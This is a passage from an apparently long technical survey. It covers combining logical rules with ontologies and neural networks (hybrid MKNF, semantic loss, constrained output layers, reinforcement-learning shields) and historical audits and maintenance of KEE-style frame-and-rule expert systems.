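| Guardedness | One condition contains every variable | Yes |

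Guardedness excludes the rule about bad children because no single condition in that rule mentions the child, the sibling and the parent together. Heymans and colleagues show that checking a guarded combination for consistency can take doubly exponential time.

Motik and colleagues expect the DL-safety restriction to matter little for retrieving records about known objects, but much more for processing natural language, where many conclusions concern things without names.

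### Open and closed worlds

None of the rules so far uses the word "not". Ontologies and rule languages usually treat missing information differently. Ontologies make the open-world assumption, under which a statement that nobody can prove or refute is unknown. Rule languages and databases commonly make the closed-world assumption, under which a statement that nobody can prove is false. Once somebody has allowed TRUCK1 a second colour, "TRUCK1 is red" is unknown under the first assumption and false under the second.

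Some applications need both open-world and closed-world reasoning. *Query-driven Procedures for Hybrid MKNF Knowledge Bases* (Alferes, Knorr and Swift, 2010) cites a project that matched patients' records to clinical trial criteria. If a patient has no result for a laboratory test, nobody should assume the result was negative. But if the pharmacy data do not list a drug, it is reasonable to infer that the patient is not taking it.

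Boris Motik and Riccardo Rosati introduced hybrid MKNF (minimal knowledge and negation as failure), which combines the two assumptions in one logic. Its rules can use two operators. **K** A means that A is known, or true in every situation compatible with the knowledge base, and **not** A means that A is not known. An author can therefore choose between the two assumptions for each condition. The rules must still be DL-safe to guarantee decidability, so the unnamed owner remains a problem.

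Choosing the wrong operator can be dangerous. *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (Raveendran Nair Sheela, Rey and De Grancey, 2026) gives the example of a rule for deciding whether an airport runway is open. In the first version, a runway is open if it belongs to an airport, is not known to be closed and is not known to have an obstacle. If the obstacle data arrive late, this rule still classifies the runway as open. The corrected version replaces **not** obstacle with **K** ¬obstacle, which requires knowing that there is no obstacle.

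The correction needs classical negation, the ¬ in that condition, which an earlier method for computing the consequences of hybrid MKNF did not support in rules. Rule writers could define an opposite for a predicate, but only if the predicate applied to a single object, and "obstacle" relates an airport to a runway. They could also add a separate predicate for "confirmed clear", but then a runway could be both confirmed clear and confirmed obstructed without formal contradiction. With ¬, the two reports contradict each other, so a checking procedure can find the conflict. Raveendran Nair Sheela and colleagues define the extended language and a procedure for computing its consequences. But their corrected rule still uses **not** for closures, so it would treat a runway as open if the closure notice were late.

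To improve efficiency, Alferes and colleagues designed a procedure that works backward from a query, such as one about a single patient's medication. When the rules alone cannot prove a statement, the procedure calls an oracle, a separate reasoner for the ontology, which returns further statements that would be enough to prove it. The rule engine then tries to prove those. If the oracle is fast enough, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time in the amount of data.

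Hybrid MKNF is one of several ways to define what the combination means. *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination* (de Bruijn, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) compares six ways of translating rules into another logic that can also hold an ontology. All six preserve the simple facts that follow from the rules alone, but they can give different results once joined to an ontology. Someone who tests the rules separately and gets the expected facts may therefore still not know what the rules will imply in the combined system.

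### If one part is learned

These theorems apply to two sets of statements with defined meanings. A neural network is not a set of statements, so the tests above cannot establish whether joining it to a given set of rules is decidable.

In the simplest pairing, a network reports a finite list of facts about named things, and function-free Horn rules apply only to that list. Forward chaining then ends even if the rules are recursive. This design has the benefit of DL-safety but also its limitation, which is that the rules can't apply to anything without a name. Suppose a reader writes to the library that a neighbour has returned the atlas. The extraction program must either leave out the neighbour or invent a name. If the letter mentions the neighbour again and the program invents a name for each mention, it could record one person as two.

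If a network reports only definite facts, the rules can also fail to derive the kind of conclusion Motik and colleagues drew about Oedipus. If a letter makes clear that a reader has lost either the atlas or the dictionary, and the charge is the same for both, the reader owes that charge. But the network reports neither loss because neither is certain, so the rules cannot derive the charge.

The procedure of Alferes and colleagues relies on an oracle whose answers follow from the ontology. If a designer replaced the oracle with a network, nobody could guarantee that its answers would follow from the ontology. The choice of negation affects how much damage the network's mistakes do. If an image classifier reports obstacles on a runway, every obstacle the classifier misses counts as evidence that the runway is clear under the first of the two runway rules. The corrected rule avoids this by requiring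 a report that the runway is clear, but a classifier could get that wrong too.

The learned part could instead produce the rules. Lisi describes inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that fit a set of examples, given background knowledge that can include an ontology. The resulting rules are readable, and a program can check whether they are DL-safe from where their variables occur. Lisi warns that they may still be wrong and need editing. People might accept that because reviewing rules seems to be faster than writing them. By one estimate, experts working on Cyc, a very large hand-built knowledge base, wrote about three rules an hour but could review about twenty.

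## Formal results on joining rules to a learned model

Researchers have proved several results about what rules can do to a neural network's outputs, which are usually probabilities, although the theorems on ontologies and rules do not apply to the network itself. The strength of the guarantee depends on where the rule acts. A rule that only affects the network's training score is a soft constraint. A rule that removes forbidden outputs from the trained network, or stops forbidden actions before they take effect, can be a hard constraint, which no output breaks.

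### Penalties during training

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned rules like "a vehicle must not accelerate when there is a car ahead" into a training penalty called semantic loss. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's outputs satisfy the rule, assuming the outputs are independent.

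Suppose a rule forbids accelerating when there is a car ahead, and a network gives a probability of 0.5 to a car ahead and 0.7 to accelerating. If the two are independent, they occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The outputs therefore satisfy the rule with probability 0.65, and the penalty is −ln 0.65, or about 0.43. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight the designer chooses and adds the result to the ordinary measure of error.

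Xu and colleagues prove that their penalty is the only one, apart from a constant factor, that meets their list of conditions. Logically equivalent rules always give the same penalty, so an editor can reword a rule without affecting the training. Penalties that use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth, can change with the wording.

This theorem covers only the penalty and does not limit what the network does after training. If occasionally breaking the rule lets the network match more of its training examples, the weighted sum may be lower than if the network always followed the rule.

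The penalty can also push the network in the wrong direction, because it falls when the predicted probability of a car falls, not only when the probability of accelerating does. With the numbers above, a small cut in the probability of a car lowers the penalty 1.4 times as much as an equal cut in the probability of accelerating. Labelled pictures of cars counteract this, but a network trained with few labels could partly satisfy the rule by failing to detect cars.

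Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured how often networks trained with penalties produce valid outputs. In one task a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid. Its marks formed a valid path in 7.0% of cases without a penalty and in 75.2% with semantic loss. An extension described in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024), which also pushes the network to commit to few of the allowed outputs, raised the figure to 91.6%. Semantic loss helped much less on a harder task, finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II, where it raised the share of valid paths from 56.9% to 61.2%.

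### Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

Ahmed and colleagues propose replacing the network's last layer with a *semantic probabilistic layer*, which computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y is a complete combination of outputs, such as "car, wait". The network alone gives that combination probability q. The factor c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it does not, so every forbidden combination ends up with probability zero. Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. With this layer, all the paths on the Warcraft maps were valid, and the share that exactly matched the reference path rose from 55.0% for the network alone to 78.2%.

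The guarantee holds even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, because it comes from the arithmetic and does not depend on what the network learned. It requires at least one allowed combination to have a probability above zero. The program also needs a way to compute Z without listing every combination. Ahmed and colleagues do this by writing both q and c as circuits of sums and products. They prove that if the two circuits have compatible structures, the computation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. But the circuit for a set of rules can be exponentially larger than the rules, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*.

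In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) reduce the computation needed to use such a layer by handling the outputs one at a time. A program first works out, from the rules alone, how each choice restricts later ones. When an input arrives, the layer goes through the outputs in order, keeping the value the network predicts if the rules still allow it and otherwise taking the most probable allowed value. Konathala and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the rules, provided the rules do not contradict one another. Working out the restrictions in advance can still take exponential time, depending on how many earlier outputs the rules link, directly or indirectly, to a single later one.

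On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, CASPER produced a valid path every time, but only 12.1% of its paths had the lowest possible total weight. The other exact methods exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example, and the approximate methods that finished produced valid paths in about 6% of cases.

Konathala and colleagues also trained a network with the layer in place and then removed the layer. Only 9.4% of the resulting paths on the large maps were valid, so the network had not learned to obey the rules by itself. When they added the layer to an already trained network, 100% of the paths were valid, and nearly as many were optimal as when the network was trained with the layer. A designer can therefore add hard rules to a network without retraining it, but has to leave the layer in place.

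### A hard layer and a veto on the same rule

Suppose a network assigns probabilities to four combinations of what is on the road ahead and what to do. The table shows the effect of the rule against accelerating towards a car, applied first as a hard layer and then as a veto on the action.

| | Network alone | Hard layer | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, accelerate | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, wait | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
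| No car, accelerate | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| No car, wait | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| *Total probability of a car* | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The hard layer removes the forbidden combination and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.7. The rule now always holds, but partly because the layer has changed the network's estimate of what is on the road. The probability of a car has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, although nothing on the road has changed.

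Suppose the system then acts on the most probable combination. With the hard layer this is "no car, accelerate", which was already the network's first choice, so the rule doesn't change how the vehicle drives. It only raises the system's confidence in that combination from 0.40 to 0.57. If half of all scenes that look like this contain a car, the vehicle accelerates towards a car in half of them, even though every output satisfies the rule.

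The veto doesn't change the probability of a car. It replaces "accelerate" with "wait" whenever the network combines accelerating with a car, so the whole 0.30 moves to "car, wait". This becomes the most probable combination, so the vehicle waits.

Probability theory prescribes renormalising when we learn that a combination cannot occur. If a network gives some probability to "cat, but not an animal", the layer should drop that combination and rescale the rest, even if this changes the probability of a cat. But "car, accelerate" can occur, and the rule only forbids it, so the rule gives no evidence about what is on the road.

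The problem also does not arise when every output is a decision, as in Konathala and colleagues' example of a system that recommends medicines and must never combine two that are dangerous together. It arises when rules connect something the network detects with something it does, as rules about conduct often do.

CASPER gives the designer some control over this by letting them choose the order of the outputs. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a car and 0.7 to accelerating. If the car comes first in the order, the layer outputs "car" and must then output "wait". If the action comes first, the layer outputs "accelerate" and must then output "no car". Both results satisfy the rule, and the theorem covers both. Someone who inspects the rule but not the order cannot tell which result to expect.

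### Shields

A veto can also be applied outside the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes *shields* for agents that learn by trial and error. The designer specifies what must never happen, in a logic that can express conditions over time, and supplies an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. A program uses both to compute all the situations in which the agent can still avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent within that set. It can give the agent a list of safe actions, or let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe.

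Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. The program derived the 93-litre limit, which is not in the specification, by looking ahead. This makes the shield safer, but it also means that a reader of the specification won't find every limit the shield enforces.

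Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification can fail only if the environment has first done something the abstraction excludes. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres a second, a rate the abstraction excludes, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank without contradicting the theorem. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn it into a violation.

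The guarantee also covers only what the specification states. The conditions here cover only the valve and the water level, so a tank full of scalding water satisfies them. For the rule about cars, the shield would also need to know whether there is a car ahead. If it relies on a network to detect the car and the network misses it, the shield will let the vehicle accelerate.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes the network's uncertainty into account. The rules give the probability that each action is safe, and the shield multiplies this by the agent's own probability of choosing the action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the agent would accelerate with probability 0.7 and wait with probability 0.3, and there is a 0.5 chance of a car, then accelerating is safe with probability 0.5 and waiting with probability 1. The products are 0.5 × 0.7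 = 0.35 and 1 × 0.3 = 0.30, so the probability of accelerating falls from 0.7 to 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54.

This shield leaves the estimate of a car at 0.5, but it is much weaker than a veto because the vehicle would still accelerate more often than not. The shield excludes an action completely only when its probability of being safe is zero. It is also harder to make this shield look several steps ahead, as the shield for the water tank does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that the designer would have to represent future changes inside the rules, which may be cumbersome to do exactly.

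A threshold makes the veto firm again. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allow an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability. They do not assume that anyone knows the network's error rates exactly, and they estimate a range for each rate from labelled data. Their small worked example has two unnamed states, which can stand for a clear road and a car ahead:

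1. At first, the probability of a clear road is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The detector reports a clear road. It does so 70–90% of the time when the road really is clear, and 20–40% of the time when there is a car.
3. After this report, the probability of a clear road is between 0.54 and 0.87.
4. The shield uses the lowest value. If the threshold is 0.6, it blocks acceleration, although most of the range lies above 0.6.

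The guarantee is that, with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%, the labelled data produce ranges that contain the true error rates, and if they do, every action the shield allows meets the safety threshold. Snow or a dirty lens can move the true rates outside the ranges, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The method also requires a lot of computation. The version with the proof handled only the smaller of the test problems, and a faster version that relies on sampling has no such proof.

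### Errors in the conditions of a rule

When a model only supplies facts to a rule, the conclusion is right if the rule is correct and the model is right about every condition. This makes it possible to limit the error of the whole rule. If the grounding of condition *i* fails with probability e_i, the probability that at least one condition is wrong is at most

e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n

Scarbro and Mangal use this inequality, the *union bound*, to combine the uncertainties in their ranges. They point out that it holds no matter how the errors depend on one another.

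Suppose a program applies KEE's rule for big trucks that are not red, using correct records of each truck's type and weight and a depot-gate camera that counts the wheels and reads the colour. If the camera is wrong about "at least 10 wheels" for 4% of trucks and about "not red" for 3%, it makes at least one mistake for at most 7% of trucks, and the program applies the rule when a condition is false no more often than that. If the errors are independent, the camera makes a mistake for 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or 6.9%, of trucks. If the errors overlap, for example because mud hides both the wheels and the paint, the figure could be as low as 4%. The bound is tight enough here, but it grows with the number of conditions. With twenty conditions and an error rate of 1% for each, up to 20% of cases could involve a mistake.

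An average error rate also does not show which cases the errors affect. Suppose 10 of 100 trucks are red. The camera is right whenever it reports a colour, but poor light prevents it from reporting one for a fifth of the red trucks and a fifth of the others. If the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, it classifies a truck with no recorded colour as "not red".

For 18 of the 20 trucks without a colour, this happens to be correct. The other two are red, and if they are heavy enough and have enough wheels, the program puts them in the class of big trucks that are not red. The condition has an error rate of only 2%, but it is meant to keep red trucks out, and it fails for 20% of them. The camera is already perfectly accurate on the colours it reports, so improving that accuracy would not help.

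A stricter rule could require a recorded colour other than red, just as the corrected runway rule requires a report of no obstacle. No red truck would then enter the class, but 18 trucks that belong in it would stay out until somebody checked them. Both versions of the rule are readable, but to choose between them an editor has to know how often the camera reports nothing, and neither rule includes that fact about the learned part.

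### From components to whole systems

A shield that limits the risk of each action gives a weaker guarantee over many steps, even when the agent perceives its state perfectly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers a shield that blocks any action whose risk of leading to an unsafe state exceeds λ. The paper proves that if the agent starts in a safe state, perceives its state perfectly and always has an allowed action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ at 0.1%, the bound for 30 steps is about 3%. With λ at 10%, the strictest setting in the paper's experiments, the bound is about 96%, which gives almost no assurance of safety.

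To deal with imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. A standard method called conformal prediction adjusts the size of the sets so that they contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee for the whole system that would combine the theorem about the shield with the 95% figure for perception. The 95% figure holds for data like those used to adjust the sets, which came from an agent that moved at random without a shield. Turning on the shield changes which places the agent visits, so the figure may no longer hold.

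The experiments tested the combination on a simulated robot that followed the centre line of a taxiway. Requiring more certainty from the perception network made the sets of possible states larger. The robot then left the taxiway less often, but it got stuck more often because no action was safe in every state in the set. A person or a fallback procedure would then have to take over, and the experiments did not cover what would happen next.

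Two overviews from 2026 describe the same gap more generally. Marra and colleagues, who summarise discussions at a workshop in October, distinguish encouraging a model to comply from enforcing compliance. They leave open the question of when guarantees for components extend to a complete system. Where full certification is unachievable, they suggest bounds on probabilities, certificates for single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.

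In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) report that engineers of industrial systems usually build and tune each module separately and connect the modules with ordinary program code. Such a system has no formal guarantee for its overall behaviour, and errors can pass from one module to the next. Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the hardest part of these designs to get right, but they concede that companies sell working products without formal methods.

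The union bound would let a designer guarantee a limit on a whole system's failure probability by adding up the failure probabilities of the camera, the rules and the connecting code. The designer would need a figure for each part that holds under the conditions the other parts create, and such a figure is rarely available for the connecting code. The function that Handschuh and colleagues found, which recorded "yes" whenever a model could not be reached, was connecting code.

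The proofs also depend on complete mediation, which the engineers must ensure. In the designs of Alshiekh and colleagues, every action reaches the environment through the shield, so the proof does not cover a maintenance command that opens the water valve directly.

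## Audits and field records of frame-and-rule systems

A proof about a joined system needs exact definitions. KEE's users had tutorials, a graphical editor and a running program instead, so anyone who wanted to check a KEE knowledge base first had to work out what its contents meant. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) is the final report on one long attempt, in which the aerospace company wrote a checking program called DEVA for DARPA, the US military's research agency. DEVA translated KEE's frames and rules into Prolog and tested the translation for redundant rules, contradictions and gaps. It warned users about problems but never changed their knowledge bases.

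### Checking a language without a definition

IntelliCorp kept no formal grammar for KEE, so the engineers built one by observing KEE, and they warned that it might be incomplete. They also found no formal semantics, only tutorials with examples of what users could do. DEVA's results therefore applied to Lockheed's translation, and to KEE only as far as the translation was correct.

At first DEVA ran alongside KEE and kept its own copy of the knowledge base, which it updated after every edit. The engineers attached extra code to every KEE function they knew of that created, renamed or deleted something. But KEE had many other ways of changing its internal data, its documentation was incomplete, and the order of edits could affect its behavior in unexpected ways. In January 1990 the engineers gave up on live monitoring, and after that DEVA received a new copy only when a user saved the knowledge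 base or chose to send it. A user could make a bad edit, run the rules and act on the result before DEVA had any record of the change.

This was a failure of complete mediation, and it happened even though IntelliCorp's own staff were helping. The difficulty was adding a layer from outside to a large program that its builders had not designed for one. Rule layers for learned models are often added in the same way. The failure does not mean that KEE's built-in value checks missed changes, since those ran inside KEE.

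The engineers also found that a rule's text could differ a good deal from the form in which KEE stored its conditions. In one of their examples, a flower is a rose if it is red with a thorny stem, yellow with a thorny stem, or pink with a thorny stem. KEE kept this text, but it also stored the conditions as a list of eight either-or clauses on colour and stem, all of which had to hold. One clause amounted to "thorny or thorny or thorny". DEVA turned the list back into three short rules, one for each colour, which are logically equivalent to the list but easier to understand.

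In another case the stored form lost information. In LISP, a quotation mark before a name makes the program use the name itself instead of its value, so comparing a slot's value with the variable ?X is different from comparing it with the quoted name '?X. When a comparison with a quoted name used KEE's "equal" operator, the internal form left out the quotation mark. Two rules could then have the same internal form but behave differently when KEE ran them. A checker working from the internal form would report them as duplicates, even though the original text showed the difference, and deleting one would change what the system did. Lockheed told IntelliCorp about the bug and advised DEVA's users to avoid such comparisons.

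DEVA also could not evaluate most conditions written in LISP, beyond a few expressions that were mostly simple arithmetic. In one of its tests for contradictions, it assumed that any expression it did not recognise had succeeded, and in two other tests it assumed that LISP expressions had failed. Lockheed calls both assumptions naive, and they made DEVA's results partly guesswork when a constraint depended on a long LISP function.

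### What the checker could find

Many of DEVA's tests used a graph that linked each rule to the rules whose conditions it could satisfy. If no fact or conclusion could satisfy one of a rule's conditions, DEVA reported a dead end. If a rule drew a conclusion that no other rule used, DEVA reported the conclusion as unreachable.

Other tests compared rules more closely. One of Lockheed's examples has two rules for diagnosing a car:

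- If the engine is not cranking and the petrol tank is empty, then the battery is dead.
- If the engine is not cranking and the petrol tank is not empty, then the battery is dead.

The condition about the petrol tank makes no difference, so DEVA would report it as irrelevant. DEVA found such conditions by removing the "not" from a condition and checking whether another rule already covered the result.

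Contradictions can be harder to spot because they may depend on a chain of rules. Lockheed gives the pattern in letters, but in a library it might look like this:

- If a copy is reserved and damaged, then the library does not send it out.
- If a copy is reserved, then it is urgent.
- If a copy is urgent and damaged, then the library sends it out with a warning slip.

The first and third rules have different conditions, so someone comparing only those two might not notice a problem. The second rule makes every reserved copy urgent, so a copy that is both reserved and damaged gets contradictory instructions. DEVA could follow such chains, but only to a depth of two by default. To find contradictions at the end of longer chains, users had to raise the limit and wait longer for results.

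A rule can also make another rule pointless. Later versions of KEE could explore hypothetical situations, and a rule could reject a situation as impossible. In Lockheed's example, one rule rejects any situation in which something is moving without fuel, while another removes a plane from the knowledge base if it is moving without fuel. Each rule looks sensible alone, but the first rejects every situation the second was written to handle.

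DARPA had intended DEVA for three of its projects: Air-Land Battle Management, Pilot's Associate and the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program. During the work, the engineers found that none of the three still used KEE rules, and some had dropped KEE altogether. An appeal to the KEE users' group produced no rule bases either. The engineers therefore tested DEVA on small systems of their own and on rule bases of about 1,000 rules that they generated with a program.

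The artificial rules were useful for measuring speed, and some tests ran up to a thousand times faster than in earlier prototypes. But no expert had written these rules, so they could not be used to measure how often experts make such mistakes or how much the mistakes matter. DEVA's published test record therefore includes no KEE knowledge base from the field.

DEVA checked one real system, which NASA had built to diagnose faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. The system had 104 rules written in CLIPS, NASA's own rule language. The engineers wrote a separate translator for CLIPS, which turned these into 357 simpler rules. DEVA found 4 redundant rules, 9 unreachable predicates and many rules that could never apply.

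That is a fair number of findings for a small system, although Lockheed does not report whether NASA agreed with them or whether any had affected a diagnosis. Some may have been harmless. For example, a rule can look like a dead end if it depends on a sensor reading that arrives only when the program is running. Because this was a CLIPS system, the result does not measure how often KEE's frames and rules interfered with one another.

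### Faults that need both frames and rules

Researchers paid little attention to such interference until the end of the 1980s. O'Leary (1989) observed in *Verification of Frame and Semantic Network Knowledge Bases* that virtually all earlier research on verifying knowledge bases had dealt with rules. Most systems that used frames were made with tools that had no built-in verification, so developers had to do it themselves.

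O'Leary proposed several tests for the frames themselves. A system could accept only names from an agreed list, so that nobody entered a "chair" in one place and a "stool" in another for the same object. It could report a frame that nothing led to, or a name on the list that nobody had used. With some knowledge of the subject, it could also flag a living room that contained a toilet. But that knowledge would need checking too, and O'Leary cautioned that passing all the tests would not guarantee a correct system.

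Even if the frames and the rules each pass their own tests, the combination can still be faulty. Shiu, Liu and Yeung illustrated this in 1995 with an example about insuring sports cars and Porsches. A simplified version needs only one link and two rules:

- Frames: PORSCHES is a subclass of SPORTS.CARS.
- Rule 1: if a car is a sports car, then its premium is high.
- Rule 2: if a car is a Porsche, then its premium is high.

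The subclass link makes Rule 2 redundant because every Porsche is a sports car, but a program that compares only the rules' text misses this because their conditions differ. The redundancy does no harm until the insurer edits Rule 1 to give sports cars a medium premium. Every Porsche then has both a medium and a high premium. If the premium slot can hold only one value, the result is an error or depends on which rule ran last, and the person who edited Rule 1 may never have seen Rule 2.

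Inheritance can also complete a loop that is invisible in the rules. Suppose the insurer keeps the same subclass link but has these two rules:

- If a car is a sports car, then it belongs to the top insurance group.
- If a car belongs to the top insurance group and its badge is Porsche's, then it is a member of PORSCHES.

Neither rule concludes that anything is a sports car, so the rules alone contain no loop. The subclass link adds one when a program chains backward to find out whether a certain car is a sports car. The program can establish this by showing that the car is a Porsche, but that requires the insurance group, which in turn depends on whether the car is a sports car. Unless the program keeps track of its unresolved goals, it will loop forever.

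DEVA had an "extended mode" for this kind of problem, in which its tests took the class hierarchy into account. It could then find that a rule about patients was redundant because a similar rule covered all persons, including patients. Lockheed explains that extended mode can reveal additional redundancies, loops and contradictions. It can also remove false alarms, since a condition that no rule appears to satisfy may be satisfied through inheritance. Lockheed gives no counts, so it is unclear how much difference the hierarchy made in practice. Later research tools added tests for interactions between rules and active values.

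Extended mode could also treat two slot names as synonyms, which was useful when a company merged knowledge bases from different teams. In one example, one rule sets the "immediacy" of a near-death patient's case to "great" and another sets its "urgency" to "great". DEVA could not detect that the two names meant the same thing, so somebody had to declare them synonymous. It then reported that one rule made the other redundant. Without that declaration, it reported the rules as an ambiguous pair.

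The constraints that people wrote for DEVA could go wrong in the same way as the rules. Lockheed compares two constraints on fathers, which in simplified form are:

- If one animal is another's father, then the two must belong to the same species and the father must be male.
- If one animal is another's father and the two belong to the same species, then the father must be male.

Suppose the knowledge base records Fido, a dog, as the father of Fluffy, a cat. The first constraint produces a warning, but the second does not, because it applies only to animals of the same species. Both constraints are easy to read, yet a hurried reviewer could easily approve the wrong one.

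### Readable rules with unstated reasons

A reader can understand what a rule requires without knowing why anyone wrote it. William Clancey examined this problem in a 1983 analysis of MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs. He wanted to use MYCIN's rules for teaching, and looked at them as a teacher who would have to justify each one to students.

One rule was that a patient under eight should not receive tetracycline, an antibiotic. The rule is clear, but it omits the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and can permanently discolour a child's developing teeth. Without that reason, a reader cannot tell how serious the harm from breaking the rule would be, or that breaking it might be justified if a child's life were at risk and no other drug would work.

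Another of Clancey's examples was a meningitis rule that required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, in that order. MYCIN checked conditions in sequence and asked the user for missing facts, so putting age first prevented it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not explain why age came first. An editor could have swapped the two conditions without changing the rule's logic, but MYCIN would then have started asking absurd questions.

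Clancey concluded that MYCIN's rules were hard to modify for people who had not written them. The writers had used the rules to express several kinds of knowledge, including medical causes, relations between diseases and a strategy for questioning patients, without labelling which was which. Clancey proposed representing each kind explicitly and separately. MYCIN had only rules, but a frame system could have held some of the missing structure. KEE, for example, had an optional slot for the reason behind a rule.

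XCON has a much longer maintenance record. Digital Equipment Corporation used this system, originally called R1, to work out which components a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is around 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

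Digital responded with a new method of organising the rules, called RIME. The name stood for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", which also summarises Clancey's advice. XCON had rules but not KEE's frames, so combining the two did not cause its difficulties. XCON showed that a company could keep thousands of explicit rules in use for years if it was willing to pay people to revise them constantly. Digital had a strong reason to pay, because the rules had to cover the new products it kept bringing out.

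### What independent testers thought of the tools

Some of the best evidence about KEE's readability comes from *Comparative Evaluation of Three Expert System Development Tools*, by Laurent, Ayel and colleagues, who had no stake in selling KEE. They tried KEE and two rivals, Knowledge Craft and ART, on a set of programming exercises. They found KEE the easiest to learn and liked its interface best. They thought a beginner would easily remember how to enter a fact such as "THE AGE OF MY.BROTHER IS 28". Knowledge Craft took at least two months of training to use efficiently.

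KEE's openness made it slower than its rivals. Users could browse its rules like any other frames, but KEE had to interpret them as it ran, while its rivals compiled their rules into a form that was harder to handle but ran much faster. Laurent and colleagues judged KEE's slowness "unacceptable for a $50000 tool" and thought it suitable only for prototypes. They also found that harder problems required extra functions written in LISP, so as an application grew, less of its reasoning was likely to remain in the English-like notation that had made KEE attractive.

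These verdicts applied to the version on sale in mid-1986, and IntelliCorp soon released a more powerful one. In *State of the Art Knowledge-Based System Toolkits*, Chung and Kingston (1988) described the newer version alongside the same two rivals but declined to rank the three. They still considered such toolkits most useful for building prototypes quickly, and reported that many companies would not buy software that did not work with their existing computers, often IBM machines.

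One suggested solution was to build a prototype with a toolkit and then use it as the specification for a new program on other hardware. This is a practical way to design software, but after the rewrite, the rules people can read in the prototype are no longer the ones that produce the decisions. If somebody later corrects the new program without updating the prototype, the two will no longer match.

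*Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers* (Dabrowski and Fong, 1991), a review of cheaper tools by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that most could trace which rules a program had applied. Few could detect contradictory, circular or redundant rules, or search the rules, for example to find every rule that could conclude a particular fact. A user could therefore usually find out how a program had reached an answer, but had much less help in predicting how an edit would affect later answers.

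Dabrowski and Fong saw advantages in joining frames to rules. Frames helped to organise large knowledge bases, and a hierarchy could sometimes reduce the number of rules that people had to maintain. But the programs ran more slowly and needed more powerful computers. Frames also required more skill. In their guide, Dabrowski and Fong rated structured menus for entering rules as suitable for regular computer users, but defining even simple frames as a job for a specialist in artificial intelligence. They concluded that non-programmers generally could not build systems that relied on the more sophisticated forms of representation. Fikes and Kehler had hoped that experts would be able to express their own knowledge, but this was still mostly impossible for the frame half of a joined system.

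As for keeping a knowledge base going over many years, Dabrowski and Fong described it as a research topic that nobody yet understood completely.

### Why organisations dropped these systems

Grandon Gill's 1995 survey of nearly 100 of the earliest commercial expert systems provides better evidence on survival. Between 1987 and 1992, organisations had abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse, and only about a third were still thriving. Gill found that the main causes were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed. Poor technical performance and disappointing economic results did not explain the losses.

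The departure of developers is the most informative of these. Expert systems were supposed to preserve knowledge when people left, and explicit rules were supposed to let somebody else take over. If reading the rules had been enough, losing the original developers should have mattered less than it did. Clancey's analysis suggests one reason it mattered, which is that the developers had never written down the rules' purposes and ordering. But Gill's survey covered expert systems in general and did not compare frame-and-rule systems with others, so it cannot show whether adding frames affected a system's chances of survival.

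Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a more technical account of the decline. Expert systems were brittle at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and cost a great deal to build and maintain. Senator adds that they often addressed only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saved little time.

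Gill asked what had happened to particular systems that organisations had already put into use, while Senator explained why the whole approach came to look like a failure. They seem to disagree about how much technical weakness mattered because they were describing different things. A system could do its job well and still be shut down because its only maintainer had moved to another department. Both accounts include the burden of maintenance, which makes it the best-supported of the explanations.

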